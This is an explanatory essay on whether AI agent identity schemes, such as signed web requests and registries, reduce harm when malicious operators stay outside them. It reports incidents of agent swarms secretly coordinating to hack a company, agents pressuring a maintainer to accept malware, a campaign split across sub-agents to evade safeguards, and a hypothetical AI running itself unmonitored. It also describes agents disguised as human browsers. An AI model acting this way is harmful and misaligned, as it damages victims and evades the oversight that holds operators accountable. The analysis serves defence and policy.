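# Does identifying compliant AI agents reduce harm if bad actors opt out?

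## What agent identity schemes do and who stays outside them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Agent identity schemes link those actions to the agent's operator (the person or organisation that runs it) or to someone a court could hold responsible for the agent. The operator may be neither the developer of the underlying model nor the user the agent is acting for. Joining a scheme helps websites recognise an operator's agent, but the main schemes so far are voluntary, so an operator who wants to break into other people's accounts can stay out. Critics therefore suspect that the schemes identify only the operators who cooperate, and that the harm comes from the rest.

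In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison examined a request that ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web for its users, had sent to a web page. Every web request carries headers, short lines of technical information, one of which identifies the browser. The agent's request listed Chrome, which it had not copied from Willison's own browser, Firefox. The only header that pointed to chatgpt.com was Signature-Agent, which came with a cryptographic signature that would expire an hour after its creation.

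Without those extra headers, the page's owner would have seen a network address and what looked like a person using Chrome. The owner could have checked the address against the ranges OpenAI publishes. But according to OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, a reference page for network administrators, a match shows only that the traffic came from a network OpenAI operates, not which user or workspace sent it. With the signature, the owner can confirm that the request came from ChatGPT, and can log, limit or block it on that basis. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, keeps a public directory whose entry *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and adds that end users can control what the agent does. So the owner knows which company to complain to, but not which of OpenAI's customers sent the agent or why.

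### Where an identity can attach

An agent can be identified through its user's account with the model provider if it runs on a hosted model, one that sits on a provider's servers and that customers reach by logging in. A provider such as OpenAI can see which account is involved, but websites cannot. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an internal database in which a provider links each agent's ID to a user account, and counts it among the privacy risks because hackers or an overreaching government could get hold of it. An account also doesn't always identify a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that some services can trace activity only as far as a pseudonymous internet user. And someone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and use, needs no account with a model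 provider. Whether identifying agents reduces harm therefore depends a good deal on how much capable agent activity runs through provider accounts.

The operator's signature on a web request can also identify who is behind an agent, as in Willison's example. This signature is visible to the website and leads to a domain name, which usually belongs to a company. The remaining option is a registry, in which an independent body records which person is legally responsible for an agent and discloses the link only under set conditions. These methods can be used in sequence. For example, a victim with a signed request in the server logs can go to the operator, which can then check its account records.

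### How a signed request works

The ChatGPT signature uses a protocol called Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, adopted it on 1 September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). Older ways of recognising a bot had become unreliable because any client can copy another's browser name, and cloud companies share network addresses between customers and reassign them over time.

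*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. The operator generates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key, normally at a fixed address on a domain it controls. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that the public key will verify.

When the agent requests a page, its software signs part of the request. The signature must cover the site the agent is addressing and the pointer to the published keys, and come with a creation time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key. All this travels in three headers, which hold the signature, a description of what it covers, and the pointer.

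The website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, then follows the pointer, fetches the public key and checks the signature against it. It can store the key for later requests. If the check can't be completed, for instance because the operator's key directory is offline, Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish that result from both a success and a failure.

The checker must look up the key and the web address together, or an impostor could get in. Suppose a checker looks up only the key, and has already learned an attacker's key from the attacker's own domain. The attacker could then sign a request with that key, point to chatgpt.com, and have the checker credit the request to OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't notice, because the checker would not have fetched its directory. Two other weaknesses remain even when everyone follows the draft. Anyone who observes a minimal signature can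 reuse it against the same site until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare, according to Rijo, suggests about a minute. The protocol also has no revocation, so an operator who loses control of a key can only take it down and wait for every site's stored copy to expire.

Even a perfect check proves only that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. To link a signature from "chatgpt.com" to OpenAI, the owner of the site receiving it must already know that OpenAI runs that domain. A fraudster could set up an unknown domain, publish a key there and send valid signatures, then drop the domain the next day and start again with another. The draft includes no measures to prevent this. Its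 intended users are "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

### A registry that leads to a person

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose tracing an agent to a legal person instead of a domain. Their proposal came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI laboratories, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which links it to a principal (the person or company that answers for it) and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In identity engineering, "pairwise" ordinarily means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two shops cannot match their records on the same customer. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be traced to an owner by the registry.

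How much a counterparty checks would depend on the stakes, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. The counterparty could ignore identity, confirm only that an identifier exists, or query the agent's profile, a record also held by a registry. The profile would list the models and other components behind the agent, the principal, what the agent may do and who approved it, and perhaps its stated goal. An agent moving a large sum might have to show that someone authorised the transfer. A neutral escrow holder could keep sensitive records and release them only through due process of law after the agent had caused harm.

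Hadfield and colleagues think that industry could start on this with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation. They do not specify how a registry should check that a principal is real. This matters because a lax registry would issue identifiers that look traceable but lead to a shell company or a stolen name. Agents are also harder to keep track of than cars, because an operator can copy, split or merge them, and the registry would have to record which agents came from which.

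Much of this goes back to the two papers by Chan and co-authors. The 2024 paper proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly a single chat session, consisting of a unique identifier and information such as past incidents. It also described possible attacks, including altering an ID in transit, forging one, or attaching somebody else's genuine ID to the attacker's own agent. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly in settings such as financial transactions and contact with real people, and thought that agents without IDs should still have access to services. The 2025 paper, which has Hadfield among its senior authors, distinguished three things that people tend to conflate. Identity binding authenticates a legal person and links that person to an agent. Certification attests to an agent's properties. The agent ID carries both. The licence plate and the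 trusted intermediary already appear in that paper.

### What an identity leaves open

An identity establishes who answers for an agent, but not whether its operator means well or the agent will behave. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, treats it as the old distinction between authentication and authorisation, since knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. Conversely, a service can confirm that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, puts identity at the bottom of a five-layer stack and trust at the top.

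Agents from some of the best-known operators have misbehaved in recent incidents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. The first case is apparently the breach of Hugging Face, which Hadfield and colleagues cite as an attack that investigators eventually traced to OpenAI. Tracing it gave the victim someone to hold to account, but only after the breach had happened. Accountability gives an operator with a reputation and money to lose a reason to take more care next time. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't stop an agent that is misbehaving now.

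In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) pairs identity checks with controls on the action itself: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These controls still work when an agent provides no evidence of who sent it.

### Who stays outside

The identified tier consists of agents that present a checkable identity linked to an operator or a responsible person. All other traffic, honest or malicious, is in the unidentified pool, which includes agents from at least three quite different groups of operators.

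Some of those outside identity schemes are honest and have not joined, or have joined only in part. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says the company signs only some of its own agent's requests, whereas OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes signature headers on every request from that product's browser. Other agents act inside the user's own browser or app, where, as Loosemore notes, a service may see an ordinary logged-in customer. In 2024, people who ran agents on their own machines had no simple way to obtain an ID, and Chan and colleagues warned that a strict requirement could lock them out or push them towards a commercial provider. Some users also have good reasons for discretion. Flanagan mentions people who need help with websites because of a disability, people managing a medical condition, and people looking for new work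 without telling their current clients.

Commodity abusers, such as spammers, ticket scalpers and credential stuffers (who try stolen passwords on one site after another), earn little per action, so they have to act cheaply and in bulk. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music synthetically and streaming it from many fake accounts. He needed many accounts because a single stream pays almost nothing. If each account had needed to lead back to a different real person, the scheme would have cost more, perhaps too much to be profitable.

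A sophisticated attacker has the money, skill or state backing to pursue a few valuable targets, and would hardly notice such a burden. In Anderson's third incident, a hacking group split a cyber campaign into pieces and gave them to separate sub-agents to get past safeguards. Attackers of this sort may also enter the identified pool. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their two papers that users can lend IDs and thieves can steal them, and a well-funded group could also pay for a respectable front. Hadfield and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI without any human principal could try to run itself on poorly monitored infrastructure. Such an AI would have nobody to register it.

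### The dispute

*Cooperation Is Not a Safety Property*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), turns the existence of these outsiders into a general objection. Current proposals, whether they rely on model providers, signed descriptions of agents, decentralised registries or multi-stakeholder frameworks, all assume that somebody willing to cooperate will issue the identity or vouch for it. The paper names four cases in which that assumption fails:

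- open-source models, which have no provider;
- laboratories that cooperate only partly and vary in how transparent they are;
- adversarial providers, who have incentives to evade attribution;
- jurisdictions beyond a regulator's reach.

Attribution, liability, audit and deterrence all depend on identity, so according to the paper they fail "at exactly the moments they are most needed". The paper proposes making resistance to adversaries a basic design requirement and concentrating research on cases where nobody cooperates.

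These four cases concern the issuer of the identity more than the person misusing the agent. A thief who rents a hosted model from a cooperative provider fits none of them, because the provider has the thief's account on file. The open-source case is also less of a problem for some schemes than for others. Web Bot Auth needs no model provider, so a hobbyist with a downloaded model and a domain can sign requests as validly as OpenAI can. It still seems hard to deny the narrower claim that a voluntary scheme cannot produce an identity for an operator who does not want one.

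Advocates of agent IDs largely accept that bad actors can opt out. Chan and colleagues conceded in 2024 that a phone scammer could choose a provider without IDs, or run the agents privately. Their answer is to let whoever controls what the scammer wants decide whether to require an ID. A telephone company can demand an ID before it gives an agent a line, a bank can do the same before a large transfer, and an online service can let unidentified agents in but limit how fast they may act. These measures don't require the attacker's cooperation, but they do depend on defenders adopting them, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them.

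Partial participation could therefore still change what defenders can do. How much it does depends on the scheme's coverage, meaning the share of agent activity, or of the harm agents could do, that it reaches. These shares can differ widely, since a scheme might cover most shopping agents but hardly any that steal. Blocked abuse may also move to another target, tool, place or method, which criminologists call displacement. Identification could even cause harm through adverse selection, where those who seek a mark of trust are worse on average than those who don't, or through false assurance, where people trust the mark for more than it certifies.

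Advocates also disagree about how to treat the remaining unidentified traffic. Chan and colleagues want services to slow down agents that show no ID. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender, not even whether it is a machine, and that their protocol gives a site no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. A site can still choose to slow unsigned traffic, as it could before, but while so many honest visitors remain unsigned, it will slow them too.

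## What identified traffic reveals about the traffic left over

How much a missing signature reveals depends on how many honest agents sign. If hardly any do, Meunier and Major are right that its absence reveals nothing about the sender. If nearly all do, an unsigned agent is unusual, and a site has some reason to look at it more closely. This is the main reply to the complaint that identity schemes only distinguish among agents that cooperate. Attackers who don't sign hide among unsigned honest agents that look like theirs, and each honest agent that starts signing makes that group a little smaller, whether or not the attackers cooperate.

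### How the pool changes

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 visits from agents, of which 10,000, or 1%, are malicious. If agents identify themselves on 80% of honest visits and on none of the malicious ones, the site can set 792,000 visits aside. That leaves 198,000 honest visits and 10,000 malicious ones unidentified, so the malicious share of the traffic left over is 4.8%, up from 1%, although the number of malicious visits hasn't changed.

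Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result. Let m be the malicious share of all agent visits, h the share of honest agents that identify themselves, and a the share of malicious agents that do. The probability that an unidentified visit is malicious is

m(1 − a) / [m(1 − a) + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

The numerator counts malicious visits without an identity, and the denominator counts all visits without one. The effect is easier to see in odds. Before anyone identifies themselves, the odds that a visit is malicious are m to 1 − m. Identification multiplies those odds by (1 − a)/(1 − h) for the visits still without an identity. In the example the multiplier is 5, so odds of 1 to 99 become 5 to 99.

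The multiplier is above 1 only if honest agents identify themselves more often than malicious ones, so attackers who obtain identities reduce the gain. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives the same condition for the seals of approval that websites display. The multiplier also grows faster as participation rises. Raising participation from 80% to 90% doubles the odds that unidentified traffic is malicious, as much as raising it from zero to 50%.

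### What this does for a detector

Suppose the site has a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest visits. If it runs on all 1,000,000 visits, it flags 9,000 attacks and 19,800 honest visits, so 31% of its alarms are correct. If it runs only on the unidentified pool, it still flags 9,000 attacks but only 3,960 honest visits, so 69% of its alarms are correct. If only 20% of honest agents are identified, 36% of its alarms on the unidentified pool are correct.

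| Honest agents that identify themselves | Visits in the unidentified pool | Malicious share of the pool | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 19,800 | 31% |
| 20% | 802,000 | 1.2% | 15,840 | 36% |
| 50% | 505,000 | 2.0% | 9,900 | 48% |
| 80% | 208,000 | 4.8% | 3,960 | 69% |
| 95% | 59,500 | 16.8% | 990 | 90% |

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) considers a harder case, in which a small computer installation produces a million log records a day and about 20 of them come from intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them.

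Axelsson didn't expect attacks to become a larger share of the records, because faster computers would produce more harmless records without a matching rise in attacks. Identifying honest agents does raise that share in the traffic left over. In the worked example, if 80% of honest agents identify themselves, false alarms fall by as much as they would if the detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of honest visits instead of 2%.

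The detector still misses 1,000 attacks, though, so having fewer false alarms reduces harm only if the site takes advantage of the change. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly when most are false, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. With fewer false alarms, the site can investigate a larger share of the alarms it gets. It could also make the detector more sensitive. With 198,000 honest visits left in the pool, the site could wrongly flag 10% of them and still have no more false alarms than it started with, and a detector allowed that many false alarms should catch more attacks.

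Some of the example's assumptions favour the identity scheme. It assumes that the detector is as accurate on the remaining honest agents as it was on all of them. But those left over probably include many homemade scripts and privacy tools, which the detector may be more likely to flag wrongly. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the remaining honest agents, only 48% of alarms would be correct. The example also counts every honest agent the site sets aside as a benefit of the scheme, although sites can already recognise some of them by their network addresses. And the site no longer runs the detector on identified agents, so it would miss any that misbehaved.

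### When people share the pool

Most websites serve people as well as agents. If the site also gets 9 million human visits that it cannot tell from unidentified agents, 10,000 of its 10 million visits are malicious, or 0.10%, before any agents identify themselves. Once 80% of honest agents have identified themselves, 9,208,000 unidentified visits remain and the malicious share is about 0.11%. The share of alarms that are correct rises only from 4.3% to 4.7%. Both figures change little because most of the traffic that hides the attackers is human, and it remains in the unidentified group. Since many agents look like ordinary browsers, this case is at least as realistic as the first.

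So a site needs both high honest participation and a way to tell agents from people. An imperfect test is less useful because people far outnumber agents, so even a low error rate mislabels many of them. Suppose a test detects 90% of unidentified agents, malicious or honest, and mislabels 5% of people as agents. It would flag 9,000 malicious visits, 178,200 visits from honest agents and 450,000 from people. The malicious share would be 1.4%, compared with 4.8% for a perfect test. In practice it would probably be lower, since attackers have the most reason to evade the test.

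In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues describe CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, as unreliable. A site could also watch for visitors who act faster than people normally do, and monitor them more closely or limit what they can use. An attacker could respond by slowing the agent down, but the agent would then get less done.

A more dependable way is to give agents their own entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. It could be a separate software interface or a dedicated block of network addresses. A service could attract agents to it by allowing them more requests there than on the pages it builds for people. Because only agents use the channel, the service can also require IDs there, which would be hard to demand from every person and older program that visits a website.

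Separating agents from people also makes an incident easier to contain. Chan and colleagues give the example of a worm, here a malicious text or image that spreads from one AI system to another. The service could close the agents' entrance while people kept using the service as usual. If it could also distinguish identified agents, it might shut out only the unidentified ones, as long as the identified ones showed no sign of infection. In the example with 80% participation, that would interrupt 198,000 honest visits instead of 990,000.

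Chan and colleagues acknowledge that all this works less well if few agents use the channel. An attacker can also always try the interface meant for people. Chan and colleagues thought it might be urgent to encourage agents to use channels while they still struggled with websites designed for people, since an easier alternative would then be attractive. By August of that year, ChatGPT agent was visiting Willison's page in what looked like ordinary Chrome.

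### Scanners that announce themselves

Internet scanning is a fair test, with real traffic, of what identifying cooperative actors can achieve when bad actors opt out. A scanner contacts huge numbers of network addresses to see which machines answer. Researchers and security companies scan to study the internet, and criminals scan to find machines they can break into. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024), a retrospective on a popular scanning tool, advises researchers to publish the addresses they scan from so that network operators can discard their traffic, but nobody expects criminals to follow this advice.

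Much of the evidence comes from network telescopes, which are blocks of unused addresses where researchers record whatever arrives. Ordinary users have no reason to contact these addresses, so telescope traffic resembles the example without people. *Have you SYN me?* (Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues, 2024) covers telescope data from 2015 to 2024. Organisations that publicise their scanning made up 0.16% of the sources but sent 32.63% of the packets, the small units in which data travels. *The Good, the Bad, and the Scanned* (Koursiounis, 2024) covers one month in 2023 and another in 2024. It traces about 51% of the traffic to between 40 and 44 known scanners, which used less than 1% of the source addresses.

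If none of those known scanners is malicious, setting them aside roughly doubles the malicious share of the remaining packets, but it does almost nothing for an analyst who investigates one address at a time. The same may be true of AI agents. If a few large operators send most of the honest traffic, their signatures would save a lot of work for a site that inspects every request, but much less for one that investigates each operator.

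Known scanners can also give a misleading picture of what attackers want. Collins, Hussain and Schwab (2023) found in *Identifying and differentiating acknowledged scanners in network traffic* that scanners who announce themselves behave predictably and look for different services, and presumably different weaknesses, from other scanners. Of the scanning traffic on the port that websites use for encrypted connections, Griffioen and colleagues attributed 41% to organisations that publicise what they do. They warn that researchers who leave such traffic in their data are essentially studying scans by people like themselves.

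It also seems easier to keep a list of honest scanners than a list of hostile ones. Griffioen and colleagues found that the organisations' addresses kept returning, many of them every day, while most others didn't. They expect shared blocklists to be fairly ineffective, because a hostile scanner will have moved on before others receive the list. Anand, Dainotti and colleagues are more hopeful about blocking in *Aggressive Internet-Wide Scanners* (2023). They plan to publish daily lists of the heaviest scanners, reasoning that a few addresses account for much of the traffic. Blocking those addresses could reduce the volume, even if it didn't stop a patient attacker who keeps changing addresses.

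Anand and colleagues also measured scanner traffic on a network with ordinary users. They counted a scanner as aggressive if it contacted at least a tenth of their telescope's addresses in one scan. In 2022, scanners that had disclosed their purpose sent 24% of the packets that the telescope received from aggressive scanners. On 1 October that year, the same kind of scanner sent only 0.9% to 2.5% of all packets at three main routers of Merit, an internet provider serving more than a million users, so removing those packets would hardly change the mix of traffic there.

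But the disclosures would be very useful to an operator who first picked out the aggressive scanning. Anand and colleagues counted the aggressive scanners' packets for that day and found that scanners with a disclosed purpose sent about 40% of them at one router, half at another, and nearly all at the third. An operator alarmed by the scanning at the third router could have ruled out most of it immediately.

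The remaining traffic isn't necessarily hostile. Anand and colleagues found around 7,600 addresses that belonged to organisations with a disclosed purpose but were missing from the public list. Identification also helps less with types of scanning that few honest scanners do. *Spoki* (2021) examined scanners that make contact twice, usually within a few seconds. Excluding well-known scanning projects removed only 1.21% of these events, compared with 8.43% of events that began with a normal connection request.

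AI agents are harder to detect than scanners, because contacting unused addresses immediately identifies a scanner, while an agent buying a concert ticket may look just like a person buying one.

### When silence becomes a bad sign

So far the share of honest agents that identify themselves has been an assumption. An economic argument that this share should rise by itself goes back to two 1981 papers, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

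In Milgrom's version, a seller knows how good a product is and the buyer doesn't. The seller can withhold evidence but can't falsify it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. If every seller stays silent, the buyer has to assume that each product is average, so sellers with above-average products gain by showing their evidence. Once they do, the average among the silent sellers is lower, and the best of those gain by showing theirs. This continues until the buyer assumes the worst of any silent seller, and full disclosure becomes the seller's best strategy.

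By the same logic, agent operators with good records would identify themselves so that sites didn't treat them as strangers. The agents still unidentified would look worse on average, which would push the next-best operators to identify themselves too. Large companies could speed this up. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such companies might avoid AI systems without IDs, much as browsers warn people about websites without encrypted connections.

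Milgrom's result requires that sellers can disclose information at no cost and that buyers can detect when a seller is withholding something. The second condition brings back the problem of telling agents from people, because a site can't count a missing agent identity against a visitor who may be a person with none to show.

The process stops partway because identification is a burden to operators. In a simple example, operators are spread evenly from 0 to 100 on a scale of trustworthiness. A site treats identified operators according to their own scores and silent ones according to the silent group's average. If the burden of identification is equivalent to 15 points, an operator who scores 30 ends up with 15 by identifying itself and the same by staying silent, because a silent group running from 0 to 30 averages 15. Only operators above 30 identify themselves, which leaves some reasonably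 honest operators in the silent group with the worst.

Privacy also weakens the inference, because people have more reasons to withhold information than Milgrom's sellers, who have only poor quality to hide. Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that losing anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. An operator might also leave a shopping agent unidentified because it expects the shop to charge agents more or turn them away.

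Some operators also leave requests unsigned because they have never heard of these schemes or use software that can't sign. A site can't tell them apart from operators who refuse. Many sites may not check signatures, and an operator loses nothing by sending those sites unsigned requests. A signature is also weaker evidence than a product demonstration because it doesn't prove good conduct, so an honest new operator with no record would gain little by signing.

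For these reasons, some honest agents are likely not to identify themselves, and even a small share of them can outnumber the malicious ones. In the example with 80% participation, 95% of unidentified visits are still honest, even when human visits are excluded. A site that blocked them all would turn away about 20 honest visits for each malicious one. An unidentified visit would be more likely malicious than honest only if about 99% or more of honest agents identified themselves. On a service where 10% of agent visits were malicious, that threshold would be about 89%. Below those levels, a lack of identification may justify a closer look, but a site that treats it as proof of bad intent will usually be wrong.

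## Who identifies, who hides and who impersonates on today's web

Current participation is far below those levels. Arkose Labs, which sells online fraud protection, studied AI agents on its customers' login, registration and checkout pages between July and September 2026. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions included no verified identity disclosure.

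At that rate, setting identified agents aside does almost nothing to help a site find malicious ones. Arkose classified 77.4% of all agent sessions as legitimate. Even if every other session was malicious and none of those disclosed an identity, malicious sessions would make up 23.0% of the sessions left after removing the identified ones, compared with 22.6% of all sessions.

### How many agents prove who runs them

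Arkose could count only the sessions it recognised as coming from agents. It will have missed the best-disguised agents, so the true share of agents that identify themselves may be even lower. The data also come from banking, gaming, technology and travel sites that pay for fraud protection, and agents that only read the news may behave differently.

The share could change quickly because one company's decision can affect many visits. Sessions from Muse, Meta's personal agent, rose more than 30-fold in September, and Muse looks like Chrome to the sites it visits. If Meta started signing Muse's requests, participation might jump within weeks.

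*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agent products and found that only one, ChatGPT agent, signed its requests. Seven had stable names and published network addresses that a site could check. Six used names like Chrome's and connected from home or local networks, which made them look like people. The company behind one agent, Browser Use, advertised that the agent could bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

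The count of one product in 30 that signs its requests somewhat understates participation among agents that browse the web, because 13 of the 30 were business automation platforms, many of which work mainly through connections to a company's own records. The count is also slightly out of date, because Google now signs some of its agent's requests. It also doesn't measure how much traffic each product sends.

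Companies that filter traffic for many websites are best placed to measure what share of agent requests are signed, but the totals they publish mostly measure other things. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites is automated, with AI agents the fastest-growing part. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that DataDome, which also sells bot protection, counted nearly 25 billion agent requests on its network in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5%. Neither total separates signed requests from unsigned ones, and no operator appears to have published the signed share for its whole network.

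### Attackers who borrow an agent's name

Some traffic that carries an agent's name is fake. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a large example that Cequence, a security company whose products include bot detection, found in October 2026. An online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week under the name of a widely used consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk.

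That was about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries in the same week. This compares one bulk attack with ordinary use, so it gives an idea of how much traffic a single attacker can send under someone else's name, but not of what share of visits under such names are fake. Cequence itself decided which visits were genuine, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

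A script can easily impersonate an AI bot because the name in a request header is just text that the script supplies. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*, describes a scanner that used the names of 32 AI bots, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers, while searching websites for passwords, private keys and cloud configuration files.

If the real consumer agent had signed every request, the marketplace could have rejected all 414,210 visits without first watching what they did, because the attackers didn't have the operator's private key. This wouldn't work if the operator signed only some requests, as Google does, because an unsigned visit under its name could be genuine.

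A signature also wouldn't have ended the attack, because the attackers could have dropped the agent's name and posed as human visitors using an ordinary browser. They presumably chose the name because some sites let well-known agents through, so losing it would have been a setback, though probably a small one at a site that also lets most browsers through.

A site may not need signatures to detect the scanner. If the real operator publishes its network addresses, as OpenAI does, a site can already check whether a visitor using the operator's name comes from one of them. The scanner could then succeed only on sites that skip this check, as many probably do. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten in.

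Cequence advises ignoring the name a visitor gives and watching what it does during the session. A visitor that opens only the sign-in page, and fails every time, is an attacker whatever it calls itself. Cequence says this kind of analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days at one global consumer brand, and that about 82% of them looked too harmless to trigger conventional bot detection. This supports the advice, although the figures come from the company selling the analysis. It also means the marketplace could have caught its attackers without an identity scheme, though somewhat later.

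A valid signature wouldn't prove that an AI agent was at work. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, much as a script can log in to a person's account with the right password.

### An honest agent that looked like a browser

Cequence found the opposite disguise at a large telecom carrier, where an AI agent looked like a person using a normal desktop browser. In September 2026, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on the carrier's sites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in to customers' accounts, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills, checked whether old phones qualified for a trade-in and put new ones in shopping carts.

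The release of a new browser version exposed it. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt that version. In the new stream, the share using it went from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a fleet of browsers that it runs in the cloud. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let them continue under monitoring.

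If the requests had been signed, the carrier would have known from the first day which company was sending the traffic. It could have contacted that company or limited the agent's traffic before the volume grew. Instead it had to rely on a clue that appears only when a browser changes version, and which an operator could remove by staggering its updates.

The carrier could not have learned from the signature whether each customer had asked the agent to act. The completed multi-factor authentication suggests that the customers cooperated, since they usually have to supply or approve a code. But a thief who controlled both an account and the phone or mailbox that receives the codes could have sent the same agent, and its requests would have carried the same operator's signature.

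How much this matters depends on what the agent is doing. Cequence also examined 281,627 agent visits sampled from five industries in mid-October. In 85% of them, the agent was reading pages or comparing products. In about one in seven, or roughly 40,000, it booked, bought, signed in or managed an account. An impostor can do far more damage in those visits, so a site could reasonably leave most agents unidentified and ask for identification where money or control of an account changes hands. However, the sample can include only agents that Cequence recognised, and disguised ones may sign in and buy more often, like the agent at the carrier.

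Arkose classes Muse as one of the "non-disclosing good agents". Another agent, Instinct, used techniques that attackers also use, and 96.8% of its sessions looked medium or high risk. Yet Arkose linked no session from either agent to an attack. Hiding hurts both sites and the agents' users, because a site that acts on those risk scores wastes effort and turns away real customers.

### Why honest companies don't identify their agents

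Even so, a company can have good commercial reasons to hide its agent. One is that sites can block the agents they recognise. In November 2026 Cloudflare introduced controls that let a site's owner choose, for each of the main personal agents, whether to allow it, block it on pages with ads or block it everywhere. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Agent Controls* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's warning that assistants it doesn't recognise "appear as ordinary traffic". A disguised agent can therefore avoid these blocks because it is treated like a human visitor.

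Cloudflare recommends allowing personal agents and allows them by default on new sites, so being recognised is less risky than it sounds. But the owner can change the setting at any time, and a shop has a motive to do so if it earns money from advertising or wants customers to see its own recommendations. Operators also lose little by hiding their agents at the many sites that let every test bot in.

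An operator might also worry that a site will show a declared agent different content than it shows people. The evidence for this is weaker. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that content written for agents alone is rare, although it cites a news report that the publisher Time has begun serving ads to AI agents. The paper still calls an agent's declaration a liability as long as agents can't prove what they are.

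Other companies object on principle. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose built-in agent can shop for its user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports Perplexity's argument that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for someone, and so needn't follow robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the pages that bots should leave alone. By the same reasoning, a shop has no more right to know that a customer is using an agent than to know that the customer has sent a human assistant.

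Comparing an agent to a secretary is reasonable when one customer is buying one kettle, but it works less well when a single company runs the agent for a very large number of customers at once, faster than any person could work. The *Index* notes that Perplexity publishes names for its bots, but that Cloudflare documented undeclared crawlers using generic names to get around sites' blocks. Undeclared crawling is harder to defend as helping a user, because a crawler may be collecting pages that no particular person has asked for.

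### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon objected to Perplexity's Comet browser partly because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent, and threatened legal action in 2025. A lower court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon's platform in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned the ban in August (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026).

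The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer-hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed the servers through the agent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. It also thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

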